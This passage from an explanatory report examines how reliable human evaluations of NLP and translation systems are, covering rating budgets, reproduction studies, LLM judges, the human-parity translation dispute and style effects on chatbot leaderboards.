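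### More outputs or more ratings of each

The finding in favour of more documents follows from a short calculation. Suppose the quality of a system's outputs varies with standard deviation S, and ratings of the same output vary with standard deviation R. If a team collects K independent ratings for each of N outputs, the variance of the system's average score is

variance = S² / N + R² / (N × K)

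With a fixed budget of B ratings, N equals B / K, and the formula becomes

variance = (K × S² + R²) / B

The variance rises with K, however noisy the raters are. Rating an output again reduces only the rating noise, while rating a new output also reduces the error from the choice of outputs. If S and R are equal, rating each output twice makes the variance 50 percent larger than rating twice as many outputs once each.

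Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) give what looks like the opposite advice in *Forest vs Tree*. They looked for the fewest total ratings needed to compare two models reliably, using datasets in which several people had labelled each item, along with simulated data modelled on those datasets. For every dataset, at least one measure of performance needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the design that needed the fewest almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

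Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average rating, while Pandita and colleagues had models label the items and measured how closely the labels matched people's. Suppose two programs predict how toxic people will find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people's ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 0.3. Program A always predicts the true average, and program B is always 0.1 too high. Each program's error is the distance between its prediction and the average of the ratings collected.

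With one rating per comment, that rating is often far from the true average, so even the perfect program appears to make large errors. The average errors appear to be about 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B. With 100 ratings per comment, they are about 0.02 and 0.10. If the team collects 1,000 ratings in total, the gap between the programs is about 4 standard errors when it rates 1,000 comments once each, and about 7 when it rates ten comments 100 times each. Ten comments would be too few in practice, because a real program's errors vary from one comment to the next, but the example shows why extra ratings can help more than extra items.

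Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran simulations based on real ratings of toxic and offensive posts. When they compared two models on measures of average error, as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile, and a study with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings of each to reach significance. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer to people's ratings than the other, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. A small change in an item's average rating changes both models' errors but seldom changes which model is closer.

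Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that a team should add items if a model only has to match the majority's label, and add raters if it has to reflect the range of opinion. A team choosing between two chatbots by average score or share of votes is in the same position as Riley and colleagues and should normally collect more prompts. A team testing a filter that predicts how many people will find a comment offensive needs many ratings of each comment.

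The number of raters matters separately from the number of ratings per output, because ratings from the same person are correlated. A study with three raters depends heavily on those three, however many outputs they judge. Suppose a team can afford 300 ratings for each system. It could ask three people to rate the same 100 outputs, or 30 people to rate ten different outputs each. The second plan uses ten times as many people and covers three times as many outputs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends more raters per item, but it considers larger studies, not how to divide a fixed number of ratings.

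### Rankings under changing sets of annotators

When several people do rate the same answer, the team has to combine their ratings. Majority vote can make the result fragile. If two of three annotators call an answer correct, it gets full credit, but replacing one of the two with a stricter person could leave it with none. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a method that avoids such jumps. It estimates how often each annotator gives each label to answers of each true quality, and uses these estimates to calculate the probability that an answer is wrong, partly correct or correct. The answer's credit is

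credit = 0 × P(wrong) + 0.5 × P(partly correct) + 1 × P(correct)

so a change of annotator usually shifts the credit a little instead of reversing it. The researchers compared this method with majority vote and with Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979 that also estimates each annotator's reliability but then assigns every answer a single label. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the annotators and recorded how far each system's rank moved:

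| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are average standard deviations in rank, so lower is more stable. On MT-Bench, where annotators agreed unanimously on only 17 percent of answers, the new method reduced the standard deviation by about a quarter. But with all the annotators included, the three methods ranked the six chatbots in the same order. The perfect results on ConvAbuse and QAGS are weak evidence of stability, since each dataset had only two systems, with widely separated scores. The new method was the least stable on MSLR, where 78 annotations were too few for it to estimate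 how reliable each annotator was.

An analyst's choice could affect the ranking as much as a change of annotators. The MT-Bench data consisted of pairwise votes, which Bonagiri and colleagues converted into labels for individual answers in six different ways. GPT-4 ranked first and GPT-3.5-turbo second under five of the conversions, but the two swapped places under the sixth, which counted ties as wins. The other four chatbots kept their ranks under all six.

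In simulations where the researchers knew the true scores, the more stable method was sometimes less accurate. With three ratings per answer, STABLEVAL's rankings were slightly more stable than those from majority vote, but its scores had a higher mean squared error (0.0057, against 0.0048 for majority vote). Bonagiri and colleagues also warn that their method may not remove biases in the annotations.

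### How many ratings small differences need

Resampling can also show whether studies are large enough to find the differences teams care about. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69 percent of the comparisons, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. For 34 percent of the comparisons, the papers did not report how many ratings each item received.

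The researchers estimated the power of such studies by measuring how much raters and items varied in several large datasets and simulating new studies with the same variation. With typical variation, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80 percent power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference equals 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a very large improvement for a mature system. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 required ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

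Summarization research had the same problem. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that human evaluations typically covered 50 to 100 articles, which gave 80 percent power only if the systems differed by more than 5 points in ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic measure of how many words from a reference summary a system reproduces.

The closest evidence to real launch decisions comes from Microsoft Translator. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons between pairs of systems from two years of the company's internal evaluations. Each comparison used about 1,200 judgments on a scale from 0 to 100, far more than a typical academic study. For each language pair, the researchers found the smallest difference above which at least 95 percent of comparisons were significant, and set it against the median difference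 between the systems tested. The last column here applies the rule that halving the detectable difference takes four times as many judgments:

| Translation direction | Smallest reliably detected difference | Median difference | Judgments needed to detect the median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 3.8 points | 1.2 points | about 12,000 |
| English to German | 3.5 points | 0.7 points | about 30,000 |
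| Chinese to English | 2.6 points | 1.5 points | about 3,600 |
| Japanese to English | 2.9 points | 3.2 points | about 1,000 |

In most of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, fewer than half of the comparisons were significant. Wei and colleagues conclude that a notable gain in power would take at least two to three times as many judgments. The number actually needed may be higher, because noise inflates the measured median difference.

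Better raters would help, but evaluations would still need many judgments. Wei and Jia imagined a perfect annotator who always gives a translation the average of the scores that people would give it. Detecting a 1-point difference between systems on the 100-point scale would still take at least 10,000 of this annotator's judgments, because some translations are much better than others and the result depends on which sentences happen to be sampled. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

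Automatic metrics can reduce the noise in human scores, but Wei and colleagues calculated that even a perfect metric would usually make each judgment worth only about 1.2 ordinary ones. They found that stopping early saved more judgments. In their procedure, a team plans three equal batches of judgments and tests the result after each. The team stops if the difference is significant at a stricter threshold (p below 0.0221), which allows for the repeated tests, or if the result looks hopeless (p above 0.5). In simulations based on the Microsoft data, this procedure needed an average of about 990 judgments to match the power of the usual 1,200.

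Part of the saving comes from abandoning close comparisons early. That suits a launch decision in which the company keeps the old system unless the new one is clearly better. It suits hill-climbing less well, because a team hoping to accumulate many small gains would abandon many of them as ties.

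## Evaluations repeated by independent teams

Simulated repeats reuse one set of ratings, so they cannot show what would happen if new people judged the same outputs. The ReproHum project repeated published human evaluations with new raters. About 20 universities and companies took part, working with coordinators at the University of Aberdeen and Dublin City University. For each repeat, a laboratory recruited the raters, showed them the same outputs with the same instructions, and compared its results with the published ones. To save money, it repeated only one judgment from each paper, such as fluency, on one dataset.

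The laboratories reported their results at ReproNLP, a yearly "shared task" in which research teams work on a common problem. The coordinators planned to give each evaluation to two laboratories. Neither laboratory could discuss the evaluation with other teams or contact the original researchers, so questions went through the coordinators.

### How few evaluations can be repeated

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the coordinators first searched for evaluations that somebody else could run. They began with 177 papers from two leading venues that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They removed papers with no new human evaluation, and papers whose evaluations needed specialists such as doctors or would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat. This left 116 papers, fewer than 5 percent of which gave enough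 public information for a repeat.

They then wrote to the researchers who had published the 116 papers and received replies about 39 percent of the papers. For 20 papers, the replies supplied enough material to continue, and only 15 of those had an experiment with no important detail missing. The most common obstacle was that a researcher, usually a graduate student, had left and nobody had kept the files.

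A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), estimates that outsiders could repeat about 5 percent of human evaluations from public information and about 20 percent with the authors' help. The 20 percent figure is generous, since 20 of 116 papers is 17 percent. A check of 20 randomly chosen papers also gave 5 percent, but this represents only one paper.

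The coordinators picked six experiments for the first round and found flaws in five of them. Problems in the experiments they examined included bugs in analysis scripts, reporting mistakes, and manual interference while an experiment was running. In later rounds, they stopped trying to reconstruct every lost detail. When something was unclear, they agreed on a sensible solution and had both laboratories use it.

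Documentation was still poor in more recent papers. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that a reader would need to understand or repeat a human evaluation. The median paper gave seven. Only about half included the guidelines for raters, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. Without the guidelines, other teams can't check whether a ranking would repeat, though the ranking may still be correct.

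### Raw scores and the order of systems

A development team mainly wants to know which of two systems is better. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, therefore measures how many of these verdicts survive a repeat:

share of pairs kept = pairs of systems in the same order in both evaluations / all pairs of systems

Four systems form six pairs. If a repeat ranks five of them in the same order as the original, the share is 5/6, or 83 percent. A random ranking would match half on average. Unlike SRP, this measure gives credit for partial agreement and includes differences that were not significant. A pair that is tied in only one of the two evaluations counts as a failure.

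ReproNLP also measures how much the raw scores changed. For two scores, its measure is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average, with the bottom of the scale counted as zero. The organisers rate a result as good up to about 10 percent, medium from 10 to 30 percent, and poor above that.

The two measures can disagree. Yao and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories, and raters scored their readability from 1 to 5. Two laboratories later repeated the evaluation:

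| | Original | University of Bucharest, 2024 | University of Twente, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference questions and answers | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

The raw scores from Twente differ from the originals by about 26 percent on average, but all three pairs kept their order because the Twente raters scored every system lower. They gave Yao and colleagues' system a lower score (3.85) than the original raters had given the older system (4.08). A team that compared a new version's score with an old version's score from an earlier study could therefore reject a real improvement.

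Scores close to the originals do not guarantee the same order either. When an evaluation by Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2018) was repeated, six sets of texts received clarity scores within 0.3 points of the originals on a seven-point scale. Three of the 15 pairs still did not keep their order, because their original scores were so close together. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, conclude that in many contexts researchers care most about the order of pairs.

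### The 2025 results

In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report eight repeats of six evaluations from papers published in 2021 and 2022. They expected this round of the shared task to be the last.

| Original evaluation | What raters judged | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Whether summaries in another language are informative | 6 of 6 |
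| Hosking and Lapata | Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Yao and colleagues | Whether questions and answers are readable | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Whether sentences rewritten in a new style keep the meaning | 6 of 15 |
| August and colleagues | Whether scientific definitions contain errors | 1 of 3 or 0 of 3 |
| Gu and colleagues | Which summary is better overall | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |

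In the evaluation by Reif and colleagues, the system with the best original score came last in the repeat, falling from 90 to 46 out of 100. The other systems' original scores were mostly too close to support a firm ranking, since five of the six systems had scored between 85 and 90. Six pairs of systems kept their order in the repeat, and four of those included the one system that had originally scored far below the rest.

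August and colleagues' evaluation found a large difference between three systems that disappeared when the evaluation was repeated. Two raters had checked each definition for errors. When a definition counted as wrong only if both raters said so, the systems' error rates were 16, 33 and 67 percent in the original and 57, 51 and 54 percent in the repeat. When one rater's objection was enough, all three systems had the same error rate in the repeat, 78 percent. The repeat would have given a team no reason to prefer any of the systems, including the one that was the clear favourite in the original.

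Gu and colleagues compared only two summarization systems, so there was only one ranking to reproduce. Dublin City University's raters preferred the system that had won originally, while Bielefeld University's preferred the other. But the Bielefeld result was nearly a tie, with average ranks of 1.49 and 1.46. With about 32 documents per system, one document could produce roughly that gap.

Hosking and Lapata's evaluation had the most convincing repeats. Two laboratories, each with 120 raters, reproduced the whole order of four systems, including two that had been only 6 points apart on a scale from −100 to 100. In both this evaluation and the one by Bai and colleagues, raters compared outputs with each other. Belz and colleagues suggest that comparisons, larger groups of raters and simple response options make results easier to reproduce. These features often occur together, so the repeats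 can't show which matters. There are exceptions. In 2024, two laboratories with just two raters each repeated a fluency evaluation by August and colleagues and found every pair in the same order as before.

### How often a pair changed order

The 2024 round included 14 repeats of nine evaluations by ReproHum's partner laboratories. The results ranged from two repeats that kept all 6 pairs of an evaluation of paraphrases to one that kept 1 of 3 pairs in an evaluation of explanations for fact-checks. Adding up the published results for both years gives the following totals, using the rule that both raters must agree for August and colleagues' definitions:

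| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Repeats that kept the whole order | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Pairs compared | 113 | 41 | 154 |
| Pairs kept in order | 87 | 29 | 116 |
| Pairs tied in only one evaluation | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Pairs reversed | 15 | 11 | 26 |

Three-quarters of the pairs kept their order. Ties are less worrying than reversals, because a team that sees a tie knows that the evaluation produced no winner. Of the 142 pairs with a leader in both evaluations, 18 percent reversed. That is nearly three times the 6.5 percent that Wei and Jia found by resampling ratings of translation systems. The two figures come from different kinds of systems and studies, but one would expect a higher rate when the raters are new.

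In a reversed pair, one of the two evaluations must have picked the worse system. If every pair were equally hard and the evaluations erred independently, a reversal rate of 18 percent would mean that each evaluation picked the worse system about 10 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). But some pairs are harder than others. In the extreme case, about 37 percent of the pairs could be so close that chance decided the winner, and the rest too obvious to get wrong. The error rate would then be about 18 percent, although most of the errors would do little harm.

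This range of 10 to 18 percent leaves out two sources of error. Both evaluations used the same outputs, so an unlucky choice of prompts would affect both in the same way and would not cause a reversal. A bias shared by both groups of raters would not cause one either.

The estimate also rests on a small and unusual sample. Two of the 22 repeats produced 16 of the 26 reversals. The originals were academic studies of two to seven systems, published between 2018 and 2022, and the coordinators chose them partly because they were cheap and well documented enough to rerun. Well-documented studies may also have been done more carefully, in which case other academic evaluations would repeat less well. A company can afford more raters than most of these researchers could, which would reduce reversals, but successive versions of one chatbot are probably harder to tell apart than the competing systems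 in an academic paper.

### Mistakes in running an evaluation

In the 2023 round, some disagreements may have had nothing to do with the raters' opinions. Two laboratories repeated each of six experiments, and *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports that no repeat reproduced the system rankings on every quality tested.

Lux and Vu (2022) tested a new training method for synthetic German speech. Listeners compared it with an older method in two speech systems, FastSpeech and Tacotron. In the original experiment, 25 percent preferred the new method in FastSpeech and 31 percent preferred the old one. In Tacotron, 52 percent preferred the new method and 11 percent the old one. A laboratory in Zurich found almost the opposite, with a large win for the new method in FastSpeech and a tie in Tacotron. But when the Zurich researchers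 swapped the labels of the two speech systems, every figure came within about four percentage points of the original. Somebody had probably mixed up the audio files. Belz and Thomson could not establish what had happened or which scores belonged to which system.

Lin and colleagues (2022) collected scores from three raters for ten dialogues but kept only those of the "most experienced" one, without explaining how they judged experience. The laboratories that repeated the study found that the choice of rater could change the ranking. In the 2024 round, two teams received the raw ratings from an evaluation by Atanasova and colleagues (2020). Neither could reproduce the published averages, and the two teams' calculations did not match.

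More ratings would not have prevented any of these problems. If a development team mislabels two versions of a chatbot, repeating the evaluation from the beginning can reveal the mistake, while resampling the same data cannot.

The most puzzling conflict was over summaries of basketball games. Puduppully and Lapata (2021) asked raters to compare four computer systems and a set of human-written summaries. The simplest system, which filled in templates, came last for coherence, with a score of −53 on a scale from −100 to 100. When the evaluation was repeated, it came last again at the University of Illinois Chicago, with −20, but first at Tilburg University, with +25. Of the ten possible pairs, nine were in the original order at Chicago and five at Tilburg. The template system also came first at Tilburg for grammar and conciseness, and neither the Tilburg researchers nor the organisers could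 explain why.

### Language models as arbiters

When two repeats of an evaluation conflicted, the organisers could not tell which was closer to the truth. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tried to settle such conflicts with language models. They gave the human raters' instructions to panels of three or four models, using as many models as the original design had raters. They tested three evaluations in which one repeat agreed with the original and the other did not. The panels' results supported the original and the repeat that agreed with it, although the pattern was less clear for the grammar of the basketball summaries.

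Huidrom and Belz also used the type of disagreement to guess at its cause. In an evaluation of meeting summaries, scores from Bielefeld University barely correlated with the original scores, with those from Charles University in Prague, or with those from any of nine panels. An unusual group of raters would be unlikely to produce such randomness, so Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error matched the scores to the wrong summaries. If they are right, the Bielefeld repeat should not count as evidence about human raters, and the reversal rate for 2024 and 2025 falls from 18 to 15 percent.

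One suggested explanation for the basketball summary results is that a bug may have turned positive scores into negative ones. That would explain why the template system came first at Tilburg, but correcting for it would not restore the original order, because reversing the Tilburg coherence ranking would also reverse the five pairs of systems that already matched the original, along with the five that did not.

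The ReproNLP organisers used the method on three conflicts in 2025. For August and colleagues' definitions, the models found errors in 25, 35 and 85 percent of the three systems' outputs, the same order as in the original. For Gu and colleagues' summaries, the models' results matched those of the original and Dublin City University, but by a margin of only 0.02 in average rank. For Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences, the models' results matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs and the repeat on 9, which did not resolve the conflict. Belz and colleagues consider a result more likely to be right if the models, the original and one repeat all produce it, but stress that the dissenting laboratory may have done nothing wrong, since its raters may just have been an unusual group.

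Agreement with the models is weaker evidence than it seems. When a conflict concerns only two systems, as in Gu and colleagues' evaluation, a model that picks a winner must agree with one side, even if it picks at random. The nine panels for the meeting summaries were also not independent of each other. Each had four models drawn from the same six, so any two panels shared at least two models.

Models and people can also agree on the wrong ranking if both tend to overlook errors in fluent definitions. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotations in 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied widely with the task and the quality being judged. They recommend validating a model against human judgments before using it as an evaluator, but when repeated evaluations conflict, those human judgments are what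 is in dispute. Huidrom and Belz reply that strong agreement with one of the human evaluations provides the necessary check, but such agreement shows only that the models share the preferences of one group of raters.

A team with two conflicting evaluations could use a model's judgment to decide where to look for a mistake. If the team checks the labels and scripts and finds no mistake, a third group of human raters would provide more independent evidence than another panel of similar models.

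## Experiments that change the raters or what they see

New raters who follow the same instructions may share the old raters' biases. Researchers look for such biases by changing the procedure, for example by hiring experts instead of crowd workers or showing raters a whole article instead of one sentence. These changes sometimes reverse a ranking that had repeated reliably.

### A tie that repeated six times

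Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators did. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine translations and the professional ones. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

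The researchers ran this evaluation six times, with 15 raters each time. Three runs used the same sentences and nearly the same raters, and the other three used new sentences. In all six, Microsoft's new system was statistically tied with the professional translation, and the existing online services of Google and Microsoft came last.

On the three sets of new sentences, the professional translation still led Microsoft's best version by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. Each run had about 600 ratings per system, so the lead in a single run had a standard error of about 0.06, too large to detect a lead of this size reliably. Across the three runs together, the lead would have been about two standard errors, on the border of significance, if all the ratings had been independent. Hassan and colleagues pooled only the three runs that reused the same sentences, in which Microsoft's system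 was slightly ahead. They feared that pooling different sentences would distort the standardised scores.

### Professional translators and whole articles

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, which let other researchers test the claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the machine translation with the same professional translation. Each translator judged some isolated sentences and some whole articles. Four compared accuracy while seeing the Chinese text, and four compared only the quality of the English.

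| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy of whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English of single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English of whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, so the translators reproduced Microsoft's tie when they judged accuracy one sentence at a time. The other three differences are significant. When the translators read whole articles, the machine's small lead in accuracy became a clear loss.

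Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could translate the same name in different ways. In an article about a phone app, the human translator wrote "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the system produced "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a second problem in the choice of sentences. Half of the test set began as Chinese journalism. The other half began as English news, which translators had put into Chinese for an earlier competition, so Microsoft's system was translating it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine. Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers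 rank three translations of each sentence, with the neighbouring sentences in view. They converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better:

| | Professional translation | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese originals, ranked by professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Chinese originals, ranked by researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |
| English originals, ranked by all five | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

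The human translation's lead over Microsoft's is significant only in the first row. In the last row Microsoft's is ahead, though the difference could be chance.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation significantly higher, even though they saw each sentence in isolation. The other, easier half of the test set had helped to hide this difference. Läubli and colleagues' translators had found no such difference in single sentences, but they cast only 189 decisive votes.

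Both re-evaluations were small, and their raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two professionals in Toral and colleagues' experiment reached 0.25 and the researchers reached 0.13. The result also depended on the human translator. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) used a translation from a different agency, which had edited it heavily for fluency. Translators who read whole articles judged this version more accurate 50 percent of the time and the machine's 41 percent of the time, a gap that could be due to chance.

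Counting errors gives better evidence that the machine had not reached parity. A bilingual researcher checked three translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences, 103 of the second agency's and 81 of the original professional translation's. A larger evaluation, of English–Czech translation, also supports the critics. In the 2018 WMT competition, one system scored significantly higher than a human translation. In 2019, the organisers used only texts originally in English and let raters see the surrounding document, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system.

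Today's language models can read a whole article before translating it, so they may make fewer of the mistakes that showed up in 2018 when raters saw whole articles. But showing raters too little is a risk in other tasks too. For example, someone who rates one answer from a long conversation may not notice that it contradicts an earlier one.

### The same systems ranked by crowd workers and professionals

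*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether changing the raters would reorder a whole field of competitors, whereas the parity experiments had compared one machine with a few human translations. The field consisted of leading entries to the 2020 WMT competition plus human translations, ten "systems" in each of two language pairs. WMT had already ranked nearly all of them, using researchers and translators as raters for English–German and crowd workers for Chinese–English. Freitag and colleagues collected three new sets of ratings. Crowd workers scored the translations from 0 to 6, one group of professional translators used the same scale, and another marked errors with MQM.

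The published rankings show how many pairs of systems each method put in a different order from MQM:

| Rating method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 16 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

The WMT ranking for Chinese–English agreed with the professionals no better than chance. The two groups of professionals shared no members and used different methods, yet they agreed almost perfectly. This suggests that the crowd's disagreement with MQM had more to do with who was rating than with the rating scale.

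The rankings differed most on the human translations. Professionals using either method ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters put the three English–German human translations first, fourth and last. The last was a deliberately free paraphrase, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that untrained raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. In Chinese–English, the only human translation that WMT rated came last of nine. The crowd workers there compared each translation with another human translation instead of reading the Chinese, which may have counted against good translations with different wording.

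Noise explains part of the disagreement. WMT collected fewer than one usable rating per sentence and did not rate the same documents for every system. Freitag and colleagues' own crowd workers rated every Chinese–English sentence, but their average scores for the ten systems were all between 4.83 and 5.11, so small errors could change the ranking. The professionals were harsher and saw larger differences, giving the human translations 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine 4.03.

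Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard for judging the other methods. Agreement between two groups of professionals supports that choice but does not prove it right, since both groups could share a professional taste. However, the ranking hardly changed when the researchers counted only accuracy errors, so professional taste in matters such as style can't explain much of the ranking.

A company that used the WMT ratings only to choose the best machine would have done fairly well. VolcTrans was the top Chinese–English machine under both WMT and MQM, and OPPO, WMT's top English–German machine, was second under MQM. Decisions further down the list would have been much worse. DiDi's Chinese–English machine ranked second of eight under WMT but seventh under MQM. A hill-climbing team that relied on such ratings to compare similar versions would often have kept the wrong one.

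### Length, formatting and tone in chatbot votes

Leaderboard operators cannot easily hire experts to recheck millions of votes, so they use statistics to estimate how much voters reward style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method behind Chatbot Arena's style control, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference))

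The computer estimates γ, the effect of style, along with the strengths. For length, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS included similar terms for headers, lists and bold text, and put these and the length term on a common scale.

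Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were otherwise equal, one unit of the rescaled length difference would raise the win rate of the model with longer answers from 50 to 56 percent, equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale. That is slightly more than the gap between first and twenty-second place in late November 2026.

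Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, found similar effects in newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. Its correction covers length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. These are some of the models that moved on the two leaderboards, where statistically tied models share a rank:

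| Model | Leaderboard | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | Arena, 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arena, 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena, 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Arena, 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scale AI, 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scale AI, 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Scale AI, 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Scale AI, 2025 | 5 | 3 |

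The correction changed the leader on Scale's leaderboard but not on Arena's, where ChatGPT-4o stayed first. In Scale's data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. The newest models in that data came out in August 2025. The effect of length therefore lasted into that year's models, but the data doesn't show whether it persists in models from late 2026.

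Tone also matters, as very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. In 2025 Arena extended its correction to cover emojis and emotional tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

These corrected rankings may be no closer to the truth, because the operators only observed votes and did not vary style experimentally. As LMSYS acknowledges, working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more often correct. A correction for length would then penalise a model for good reasoning. To separate the effect of style from that of content, an experimenter would have to change an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

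### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came close to such an experiment. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and crowd workers marked the errors in the answers. The instructions might have changed the number of real errors as well as the tone, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

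Crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive answers. They found more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A team that relied on the crowd to choose the more accurate version would have chosen the less accurate one.

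Other crowd workers rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. The correlation does not prove that assertiveness raises quality scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. But in an earlier experiment in the same paper, factual errors lowered the overall quality score much less than a refusal to answer did.

The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their own checks are an imperfect standard. The models also date from 2023. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones may be harder for a crowd worker to find, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

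### When different preferences are mistakes

A developer might reply that users are the customers, so their tastes are the right target. LMSYS makes a similar point about its voters: "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

Whether this reply works depends on the trait. One test is whether raters would change their votes if they knew more about the outputs. A rater who likes a friendly tone will probably still like it after learning that both answers are correct, but one who chose an answer because it sounded authoritative may well regret the choice after learning that the answer is false.

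Läubli and colleagues' experiment applied a version of this test. Translators who saw the rest of the article judged accuracy differently, which suggests that the votes on single sentences partly reflected missing information. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers had to judge whether answers contained errors, not whether they were pleasant to read, so their wrong judgments were also mistakes by any standard. People who need a translation usually can't check it against the original, so the professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study, who could check it, are a better guide to what those people would want than crowd workers who prefer literal wording.

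Some odd-looking votes reflect real tastes. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. By contrast, Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, although few people like to wait. Its researchers suspect that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also have given better answers. Similarly, users may prefer long answers because they contain more useful information or only because they look more thorough.

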